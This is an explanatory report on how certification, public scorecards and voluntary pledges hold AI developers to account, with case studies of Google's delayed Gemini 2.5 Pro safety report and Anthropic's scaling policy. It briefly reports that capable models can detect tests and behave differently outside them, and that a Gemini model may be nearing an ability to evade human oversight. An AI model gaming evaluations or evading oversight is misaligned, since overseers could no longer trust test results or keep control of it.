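# Certification and public reputation as ways to hold AI developers to account

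## How certification and reputation are meant to hold AI developers to account

Certification and public reputation are ways to put pressure on AI developers without ordering them to do anything. AI developers are the companies that train AI models and decide when and how to release them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Research groups grade these companies in public scorecards, certifiers issue certificates for their products and procedures, and customers sometimes organise boycotts. The developers also publish promises, for instance to test every new model for dangerous abilities before release. All of this is meant to help careful developers gain trust and business and make careless ones lose them. Advocates mostly present it as a complement to law, useful where rules are missing or change more slowly than the technology.

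### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can find out within an hour of using a chatbot whether it writes decent code, but not how much time the company's safety staff had for testing, what they found, or how well the company guards the model against theft. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) calls such qualities "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders cannot detect at all without inside information. It distinguishes them from qualities such as bias, which outsiders can detect, but only after many observations or at great cost.

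The problem is most serious for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. External assessors are organisations outside a developer that test its models or review its safety decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed their work as of December 2025 and found that most had the same access as an ordinary user. When a developer gave an assessor more access, it usually did so under a private contract whose terms the public rarely saw, and it could influence the timing and scope of the work and what was published.

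*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI market to the "market for lemons" that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Used-car buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a middling price for all of them, so owners of good cars have little reason to sell. Similarly, a developer that pays for safety staff and long testing cannot charge extra for them, because a rival can make the same claims on its website for almost nothing.

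Voluntary openness does not obviously solve this. Most developers publish a model card (some call it a system card) with each model, reporting its abilities, limits and safety tests. A frank card shows regulators, plaintiffs and competitors the product's weaknesses, a risk that a company can avoid by writing little.

Customers know the reputation of an industry or firm better than the quality of a particular product, and according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a shared reputation can lead firms to take less care than is efficient. A careless developer then suffers only part of the reputational damage from its own accident, and careful developers suffer some of the rest. According to the same paper, the everyday reliability of consumer AI products is fairly visible, since benchmarks and reviewers cover it well. It is less clear that customers can judge the risk of rare,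 severe failures, because they have little everyday experience of them.

### Who makes the statement, and who checks it

A recognition scheme is any arrangement that publicly marks some developers as responsible, such as a badge, a ranking, an award or a list of signatories. Schemes that look alike on a company's website can involve very different amounts of checking.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for statements that a standard has been met, classifies them by who makes them. If a company states that it meets a standard and nobody else checks, the statement is a self-attestation. It is still a self-attestation if the company hires a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control. Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a company, process or product meets a stated standard. Accreditation is official confirmation that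 the certifying body is competent to certify.

A certificate covers only what is listed in its scope, so a certificate for a company's management procedures is no evidence about how a given model behaves. The certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, which by itself gives customers no legal guarantee. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, writes many of the standards but does not certify anyone. Accreditation is optional for certifiers. An unaccredited certifier may do good work, but customers have to find that out for themselves.

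Unlike a certificate, a rating can be given to a company that hasn't asked for one. A research group chooses a set of indicators, which are yes-or-no or graded questions such as whether a company publishes the results of outside tests, and scores every developer on them, often from public documents. A public commitment is a company's published promise about its future conduct, which outsiders can later compare with what it does. The most elaborate example among AI developers is the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

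### From a standard to a changed decision

Certification and reputation can affect how a company builds or releases a model only if six things happen in order. Somebody writes a standard, somebody checks the company against it, the result becomes public, an audience reacts, the reaction helps or harms the company, and its managers then decide differently. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call the later part of this sequence the action cycle. They studied American laws that force organisations to disclose facts about themselves and found that disclosure generally works only when the information fits into choices people are already making. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window fits into such a choice, but a report on hospital errors mostly does not, because patients go where their doctor and insurer send them.

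Voluntary codes are often worded so broadly that nobody can objectively determine whether a company complies, according to legal scholars cited in *Market Development* (2024) by NTIA, the US government agency for telecommunications and information policy. A precise standard can also aim at the wrong thing, so that companies meet every criterion but the problem that prompted the scheme remains. Cihon and colleagues call this means-ends decoupling. Precision is also a drawback in a field where products change monthly. The more detailed a certificate is, the sooner it tends to go out of date, according to *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), a report by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation based on interviews with experts in aerospace, cybersecurity and other sectors.

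The check can fail if the assessor sees only the documents that the applicant provides, or never reassesses the company after the first check. A company can then be certified without meeting the standard. AI also poses a problem that restaurants don't. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that the most capable models are increasingly able to detect a test and adjust their behaviour to it, so a model that passes may behave differently outside the test.

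Publishing information does not guarantee that anyone learns from it. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, examined eighteen disclosure policies and found the information often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended audience. Even people who understand the result and care about it need an alternative, and the resulting loss must fall on the company responsible and be large enough for managers to notice. Managers may still respond in unwanted ways. After the United States made factories report their toxic emissions, manufacturers cut their releases overall, but some only changed how they estimated them.

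The chain works only if every link holds, so it can be unreliable even when each link is fairly reliable. If each of the six links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work about 26% of the time.

### Why a mark has to cost a careless company more

The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) shows when employers who cannot observe ability can infer it from something else. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Schooling does not change what they are worth, but an amount *y* of it costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones only *y*/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will not get *y*\* of schooling if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and the more productive ones will if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions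 hold for any *y*\* between 1 and 2, so employers find that the workers with more schooling are in fact the more productive ones. An act from which outsiders can learn something, because it would cost a worse party more than a better one, is a signal.

In a simple example, a safety certificate takes the place of the diploma and brings any developer that holds it extra contracts worth 10. A careful developer already does most of what the standard requires, so getting the certificate costs it 4 and it gains 6. A careless developer would have to hire testers, rewrite its procedures and delay a product, at a cost of 14. It would lose 4, so it does not apply, and customers can correctly infer that a certified developer is careful. If audits become lax enough for the careless developer to pass with well-written documents at a cost of 8, it gains 2 by applying. Both developers then hold the certificate,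 and customers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

The certificate separates the two companies only while its worth lies between their costs. As a certificate becomes better known, its worth rises, and once it is worth more than 14, even the original, strict audit no longer keeps the careless developer out. Audits therefore have to become harder to pass as the certificate becomes more valuable, which is about when the certifier has the most customers to lose.

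Certification can even sort developers the wrong way, so that only the careless one is certified. Suppose the careful developer's reputation is already so good that a certificate would add only 3, so it will not pay 4 to get one. The careless developer, which the public doubts more, still gains 10 from a lax audit that costs it 8. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that the companies that seek certification are on average worse than those that do not.

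Promises need a separate explanation because they cost almost nothing to make. In 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory of costly signals to AI. Some signals cost money at the start, like building test facilities, and others cost money every year, like continued verification. A public commitment instead "ties the hands" of whoever makes it, and they suffer a loss only if they break it. Spence deliberately left this kind of loss out of his model because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but AI developers release new models every few months and so can build one.

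### When it pays to break a promise

Klein and Leffler (1981) concluded in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that a company will keep a promise no court enforces only if the future income it would lose by cheating is worth more today than the one-time gain. In their model, a company that earns only enough to stay in business has no such income to lose, so it always cheats.

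They assumed that all customers hear of the cheating by the next purchase. Shapiro (1980), in a doctoral thesis on reputation, stressed that a seller can cut quality without detection for at least a little while, so reputation cannot work perfectly. With that allowance the rule becomes: breaking a promise pays when

*G* > *p* × *L*

where *G* is the gain from breaking it, *p* the chance that outsiders find out, and *L* the loss if they do.

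A hypothetical developer has promised eight weeks of outside testing before each release. Trust in that promise brings it an extra $50 million of profit a year. At 5 per cent interest, that income is worth $1 billion today, which is *L*. A rival is about to launch a similar model, and skipping the tests would earn the developer $300 million in early sales. Breaking the promise is therefore profitable if the chance of exposure is below 30 per cent. At 20 per cent, for example, the expected loss is $200 million, which is less than the $300 million gain.

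An outside check raises *p*, the chance of exposure, and an audience that is ready to leave raises *L*, the resulting loss. If a shared reputation meant that half of the $1 billion loss fell on competitors, the developer would face an expected loss of only $200 million even at a 40 per cent chance of exposure, and it would skip the tests after all. The loss also shrinks if every rival has broken a similar promise, because customers then have nowhere better to go.

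The rule probably makes companies look worse than they are. Klein and Leffler assumed that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, but some founders and engineers plainly do. On the other hand, *p* and *L* are the managers' own guesses, and managers racing a competitor may underestimate them.

### Who can react, and what they can withhold

*L* is the sum of what several audiences can take away, and they differ a good deal in what they know.

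Consumers can withhold subscriptions and attention. They can switch easily, but each one has little influence, and they see the least of how a company works. General distrust puts little pressure on developers, because a person who distrusts all of them equally gives none of them a reason to improve. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59 per cent of the American public had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. CDEI adds that some sustainability labels failed because users did not recognise them.

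Business customers are a more natural audience for certification than the public because they can withhold contracts and require a certificate in their purchasing terms. Insurers are a similar audience. Some already exclude AI-related harm from their policies, Brundage and colleagues report, and better audits might give them grounds to cover it again.

Employees can withhold their labour, and some have skills that are very hard to replace. They need a certificate less than any other audience, because they can see what the company does. They can warn the other audiences if they are willing to risk their jobs or break a confidentiality agreement.

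Investors can withhold capital or demand a lower price. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 27 per cent felt they had in-house expertise on the subject and 14 per cent rated their own risk assessment as good. The sample is small, but it suggests that investors would like to reward responsible practices but have difficulty identifying them.

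Governments can withhold their own purchases. They can also withhold legal benefits, such as the protection from liability that NTIA mentions as a possible reward for certified systems, if legislators create it. They are the only audience that can make a voluntary standard compulsory. CDEI names regulation and market forces as the two things that drive companies to seek certification, and the companies that care least about their reputation may respond only to regulation.

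### Telling an effect from a coincidence

When a company does respond, it may disclose more, for example in a fuller model card, or add an internal process, such as a committee that must approve each launch. It may also change a release or design decision by delaying a model, retraining it or removing a feature. Disclosure is usually the easiest of these and changing a release the hardest. A new document or committee may lead to a different decision later, or it may take the place of one. In the terms of Fung and colleagues' 2004 study, a scheme has effects when it observably changes behaviour, and it is effective only when the change significantly serves the scheme's purpose. A longer model card is an effect, but whether the scheme is effective depends on what people do differently as a result.

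Five questions help in judging a pledge, a scorecard, a boycott or a certificate:

1. What did the standard or promise require, in terms that an outsider could check?
2. Who checked, and how much could they see?
3. What did the company stand to lose?
4. What changed afterwards: disclosure, internal process, or a release or design decision?
5. What else could explain the change?

When a company makes a change after being criticized, it is easy to overlook causes other than the criticism. The company may have planned the change months earlier, or made it in response to a lawsuit, a regulator's letter or a rival's new product. Critics also tend to gather when a company's conduct is at its worst, and it often improves somewhat from that point whether or not anyone complains. Campaigners may also choose demands that they expect the company to grant.

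Some evidence helps to separate these possibilities. The criticism probably did little if developers that escaped it made the same change at the same time, and even less if the company had already announced the change. Accounts from people who were present for the decision are better evidence than the company's press release, because the company has an incentive to credit its own good judgement or, after an outcry, its willingness to listen.

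The opposite mistake, underestimating the effect of reputation, is harder to correct because a developer that fears exposure may drop a risky plan before anyone outside hears of it, leaving no episode to study. Public controversies are therefore a skewed sample, made up largely of cases in which fear of a bad reputation did not prevent the conduct.

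## Pledges to governments and Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In July 2023 seven AI developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments were not legally binding, and a company that broke one faced no penalty. The companies intended to keep them until regulation covering the same issues took effect. The Trump administration later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place.

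The July version of the White House pledge covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it did not cover a new model that only matched its rivals. In September the White House changed the pledge to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

### Turning eight promises into 480 scores

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence of what the 16 companies had done to keep these promises by the end of 2024. The wording made this difficult. In the seventh commitment, for example, the companies promise "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children", but the text doesn't specify how much of each would be enough.

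The researchers therefore split each commitment into two to seven yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a phrase in the original text. The seventh commitment became four questions, one for each of the promises just quoted. The researchers also defined what counted as a yes. For instance, a company counts as empowering its trust and safety team if its documents identify such a team and show that it has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. They scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores.

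A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that it did what the indicator described. Press reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers assessed the company's flagship. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team settled disagreements.

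The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 76%. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but slightly over half of the final scores awarded a point, so two people scoring at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments. If two researchers with the same documents often disagreed about whether a company had kept its word, the company's managers could easily persuade themselves that it had.

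### What the companies scored

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Average scores varied more across the eight commitments than among the companies in the middle of the ranking.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
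|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming: testers attack a model to find out how it fails | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publishing reports on abilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
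| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for protecting them, but its results section gives 22.9%. Either figure is the lowest among the eight commitments. The difference comes entirely from Palantir's score. The paper lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero on this commitment, but its detailed table gives the company all three points.

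Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically got the points for marking such content, although the eight that do make them averaged 84%. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum that shares information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did under agreements that gave the institute access to their models. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

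### Why a zero may mean silence

Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. A company could have kept the other seven without disclosing anything about them, and it would have scored zero on most of the indicators. Companies also have a good reason not to describe how they secure model weights, since a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. Meta and Nvidia both scored zero on weight security but may still guard their weights well.

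The need for secrecy is only a partial defence. Each indicator for weight security was met by at least one company, so companies can evidently disclose something without giving much away. Secrecy is also a poor excuse for the 34% score on rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses, because people have to know about a reward before it can attract reports. Half of the companies scored zero on that commitment, which more likely means that they did not do what they had promised.

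The companies' own reports also don't establish whether they kept their commitments. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing facts about its models, but the researchers gave points only for sharing that went beyond publication. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws but did not specify that these covered its AI systems. Anthropic gave a better account on a web page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done about them. Outsiders can check these claims one by one, though the page is still a self-attestation.

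### Why the scores cannot show that the pledges worked

The study's scores, from the end of 2024, describe conduct after the promise. It has no data on what the same companies did before July 2023, or on what similar companies that never signed did afterwards, so it cannot show whether the promise changed anything. Wang and colleagues recognise this gap and recommend that signatories publish a report after six months, partly to clarify whether they are doing anything they would not have done anyway.

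The scores suggest that existing habits explain much of the difference between companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The later group had two months less to publish documents, but this matters little because both groups had more than 15 months. The researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. Similarly, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. The forum's members are mostly rich companies that employ people to write policy documents.

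Commercial interest also partly explains which pledges companies kept. Every company published its models' abilities, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming covered all the risks the White House had listed, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. No company could show that it helped citizens understand the technology.

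The pledges may still have had an effect. Journalists and researchers could quote them, and a company that has signed one may find it harder to stop publishing safety reports. The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better test of this than the averages are.

### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and firms outside the United States such as Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu. They promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to explain how, if at all, governments, academics and other outsiders took part in assessing risks.

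The companies' central promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to hold a model back if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set themselves.

The commitments named nobody to check compliance, so outsiders did it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, set up a tracker, and METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed the following soon after the deadline, when some companies outside the original 16 had joined:

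- Eleven companies had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The one from xAI was a draft.
- Seven had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.
- IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

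This is better evidence of an effect than anything in the White House study. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before the summit, and Google published its first in the month of the summit, so the pledge cannot explain those three. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the first half of February 2025. The deadline is the obvious reason, since companies rarely finish similar documents in the same fortnight by chance. The White House commitments set no deadlines and produced no such cluster.

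The promise was easy to check because it asked companies to publish a document. Publication does not show that the document is any good, and METR warns that listing a framework does not mean endorsing it. Nine of the 20 companies on the list had not published what they had promised, and the promise set no consequence for missing the deadline, which shows how weak the pressure on them was. The number of published frameworks also no longer measures what voluntary promises achieve, because California's SB 53 and the European code of practice have since given legal backing to much the same demand.

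### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March to August 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model that anyone could use free of charge. It advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published nothing about safety tests that day.

On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told *Fortune* that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A day later, according to the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told *TechCrunch* that there was no model card because Google considered the model an experimental release.

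Nolan and Kahn (2025) brought the criticism to a wider public on 9 April with *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, which compared the release with three of the company's promises. In the White House commitments, Google had agreed to publish reports on major new models, including safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. It had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and again in Seoul. The journalists also asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, or its American counterpart had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google did not answer, although it had given the British institute earlier Gemini models to test.

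Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. One AI governance expert called the six-page card "meager" and "worrisome". PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* notes that this first version did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.

The missing information included the results of Google's tests for dangerous capabilities. These tests measure each model against "critical capability levels", the points at which a model might pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. Google sets an alert threshold well below each level. According to the 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the model reached none of the critical levels but did reach the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks,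 and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its safeguards. The public had been using the model for weeks before Google published a card.

The May card also gave little detail about the external testers' findings. Google reported only its internal results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It ran no open-ended expert assessment of chemical risks itself, and noted that its external testers had included chemistry in their work. Readers therefore had to rely partly on unpublished findings by unnamed testers.

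A longer technical report followed in late June. According to PauseAI, neither this report nor any other that spring named the testers or said whether governments had been involved. The group called a protest for 30 June, and its *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* announced more than 100 participants.

In late August 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, which PauseAI published. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they accused the company of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments. They asked Google for three things:

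1. to treat a model as deployed from the moment when the public can use it;
2. to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable for every future release;
3. to name the government agencies and other outsiders involved in testing each model, with the dates of the tests.

Google denied any breach. A spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent safety checks "by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". This answered the question *Fortune* had asked the company almost five months earlier.

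### Did Google break a promise?

Google's best defence is that neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments set a date by which a company must publish its report. The Seoul signatories promised to *assess* risks before deployment, and Google maintains that it did. The lawmakers' demands support the company, since they would have had little reason to ask it to define deployment and accept a timetable if the commitments had already done both. PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the promise to assess risks before deployment.

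The purpose of the promises weakens this defence. Under the White House text, the reports were supposed to include the results of tests a company had used to judge whether a model was fit to deploy. Users and regulators can do little with such a report three weeks after the model's release. Calling the model "experimental" doesn't help much either, because a model that anyone can use for free exposes the public to the same risks whatever its label. Google's practice was to publish one full technical report for each family of models, after general availability, so the most detailed safety evidence would always appear after the public had access.

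Google has a weaker defence on its promise to explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments, which PauseAI regards as explicitly violated. Google could reply that this clause has no date either, and that the Seoul text allows companies to withhold sensitive commercial information, but a tester's name is rarely a trade secret. For GPT-5, released in the same month as the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and a Microsoft team among its testers, and said which subjects each had covered. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) adds that the longest continuous access any of them had was between two and three weeks.

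On balance, Google literally kept its promises on timing but missed their purpose, and it did not answer the one clear question about outside testers until Parliament put pressure on it. A court probably could not have found more than that.

Other large developers also fell short on safety reporting. OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research system weeks after releasing it, and published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 as thin as Google's. A customer wanting to punish Google for its late report would have had trouble finding a large rival with a clean record, so the company had little to lose. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told *Fortune* that if the companies kept failing, lawmakers would have to enforce clear requirements.

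### What Google has published since

Google published much fuller documents for later Gemini models. It launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and issued a separate report on severe risks the same month. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) follows the third version of Google's framework, which had added harmful manipulation to the list of dangers. At the launch, Google also named some outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research.

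The change is larger still with Gemini 4 Argon, released in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety on 13 October, and Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report that month. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons risks, cyberattacks and manipulation. Google disclosed that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching its critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information. It also could not rule out that the model was nearing a separate threshold for the ability to evade human oversight. In April 2025, the public had waited three weeks for Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had much milder findings.

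A long report can still be hard to use. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the report's length but could not interpret many of the results. He also noticed that Google switched between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash as the older model for comparison, so that Argon always came out ahead. Google reported that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which means little to a reader who does not know the thresholds.

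Google has also changed how it releases models, offering both Argon and its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, first to selected organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* describes this practice as already familiar from other frontier models. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports that Google will use feedback from these early users to refine its safeguards before offering Carbon more widely. In the 2025 dispute, critics had asked for documents and names, and nobody had demanded a staged release.

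### Criticism, law or habit

Google's small corrections in 2025 look like responses to criticism. It added the line about external testers 12 days after publishing a card that lacked it, and it named the British institute on the day the lawmakers' letter made news. Google may have planned to update the card anyway, but nobody has offered another reason why it suddenly answered a question it had avoided since April. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described a wider research partnership with the institute. The lawmakers may have encouraged this partnership too, though the two had worked together before the dispute.

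Criticism is a weaker explanation for the 217 pages Google published in October 2026, for three reasons. First, the law had changed. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, before Gemini 4. Second, the models had become more dangerous, so there was more to report. Google itself attributes the expansion to the rapid advance of frontier models and the need for greater accountability to the public. Third, Google had published detailed technical reports on earlier Gemini models, and rivals were also publishing long documents. The April 2025 card may have been an unusually poor one that Google would have improved on even without criticism.

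These causes are hard to separate because each would lead Google to publish more. The law cannot be the only cause, since the report on Gemini 3 Pro appeared before SB 53 took effect, but the longest documents came only after both sets of rules applied. At most, the dates suggest that critics obtained a few specific facts in 2025, and that law, competition and rising danger probably account for most of the growth since. None of the evidence shows that Google delayed a model in 2025 because of its pledges or its critics.

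### The accord and the Paris Call

Governments have continued to obtain pledges from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump, as did OpenAI's president and Elon Musk of xAI. Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, independent outside auditors or evaluators, and a board committee that oversees the process. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and wanted a committee of about ten people to monitor it.

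The accord fills one gap left in 2023 by bringing in outside auditors. But they report to the company's own board, and a report that stays there does not inform the public, on whose opinion the company's reputation depends.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The list of signatories is still changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four research and civil society groups. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only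 nine companies, omitting Sakana AI.

The missing signatories matter more than these differences. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion. Amazon and xAI are not on either list. Only three of the six companies that scored highest in the White House study signed.

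Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them, and open to public verification. The Paris Call does best on the second point because it sets different duties for policymakers and for developers of frontier models, whereas in 2023 a software company such as Salesforce signed essentially the same text as OpenAI. But several of the Paris signatories are not frontier developers. Synthesia makes video tools and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, so the duties for frontier developers may require little of them.

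The declaration partly improves verification. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. The repository, if built, could let outsiders compare companies without the search through hundreds of web pages that the White House study required. The text on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) page lists "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version does not.

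The wording on outside tests is much more cautious. Developers will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already invites testers on its own terms can sign this without changing anything. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use. That promise is more concrete, but nobody is assigned to check that the mechanisms work.

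The Paris Call repeats the mistakes of 2023 by being imprecise. It contains no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA objected that it had no means of enforcement. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions. The lack of a timetable is strange because the only promise with a date at Seoul was the one that visibly led several companies to act at once. Developers who sign the Paris text must disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, but the text does not specify when. A signatory could publish a model's safety card 22 days after release and argue, as Google did, that it had kept its word.

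## Anthropic's promise to pause, made in 2023 and withdrawn in 2026

Anthropic made a more specific promise than any in the pledges to governments. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from an AI developer. The company promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it already had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low, and to pause if those safeguards were not ready. It withdrew this promise on 24 February 2026, before its models had reached the levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep.

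### How the promise worked

Under the policy, Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities, and a model that had one would need stricter safeguards against misuse by customers and theft of its weights. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the chatbots of the time, and ASL-3 to models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic defined these two levels in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, intending to fill them in later. If a model needed safeguards that Anthropic did not yet have, the company would stop training or hold back the release until they were in place.

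The promise had an exception in a footnote, which Williams and Freund trace through successive versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards an imminent global catastrophe. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made it much wider. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have to press the US government for regulation. The promise now depended on what rivals did, but few people outside the company seem to have noticed.

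The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records other changes. Version 2.0 doubled the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. But anyone comparing its conduct with its promise first had to work out which version applied.

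### What the promise earned

Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund note that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them. The policy also helped Anthropic become known as the careful company. According to Williams and Freund, many people took the pause commitment to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

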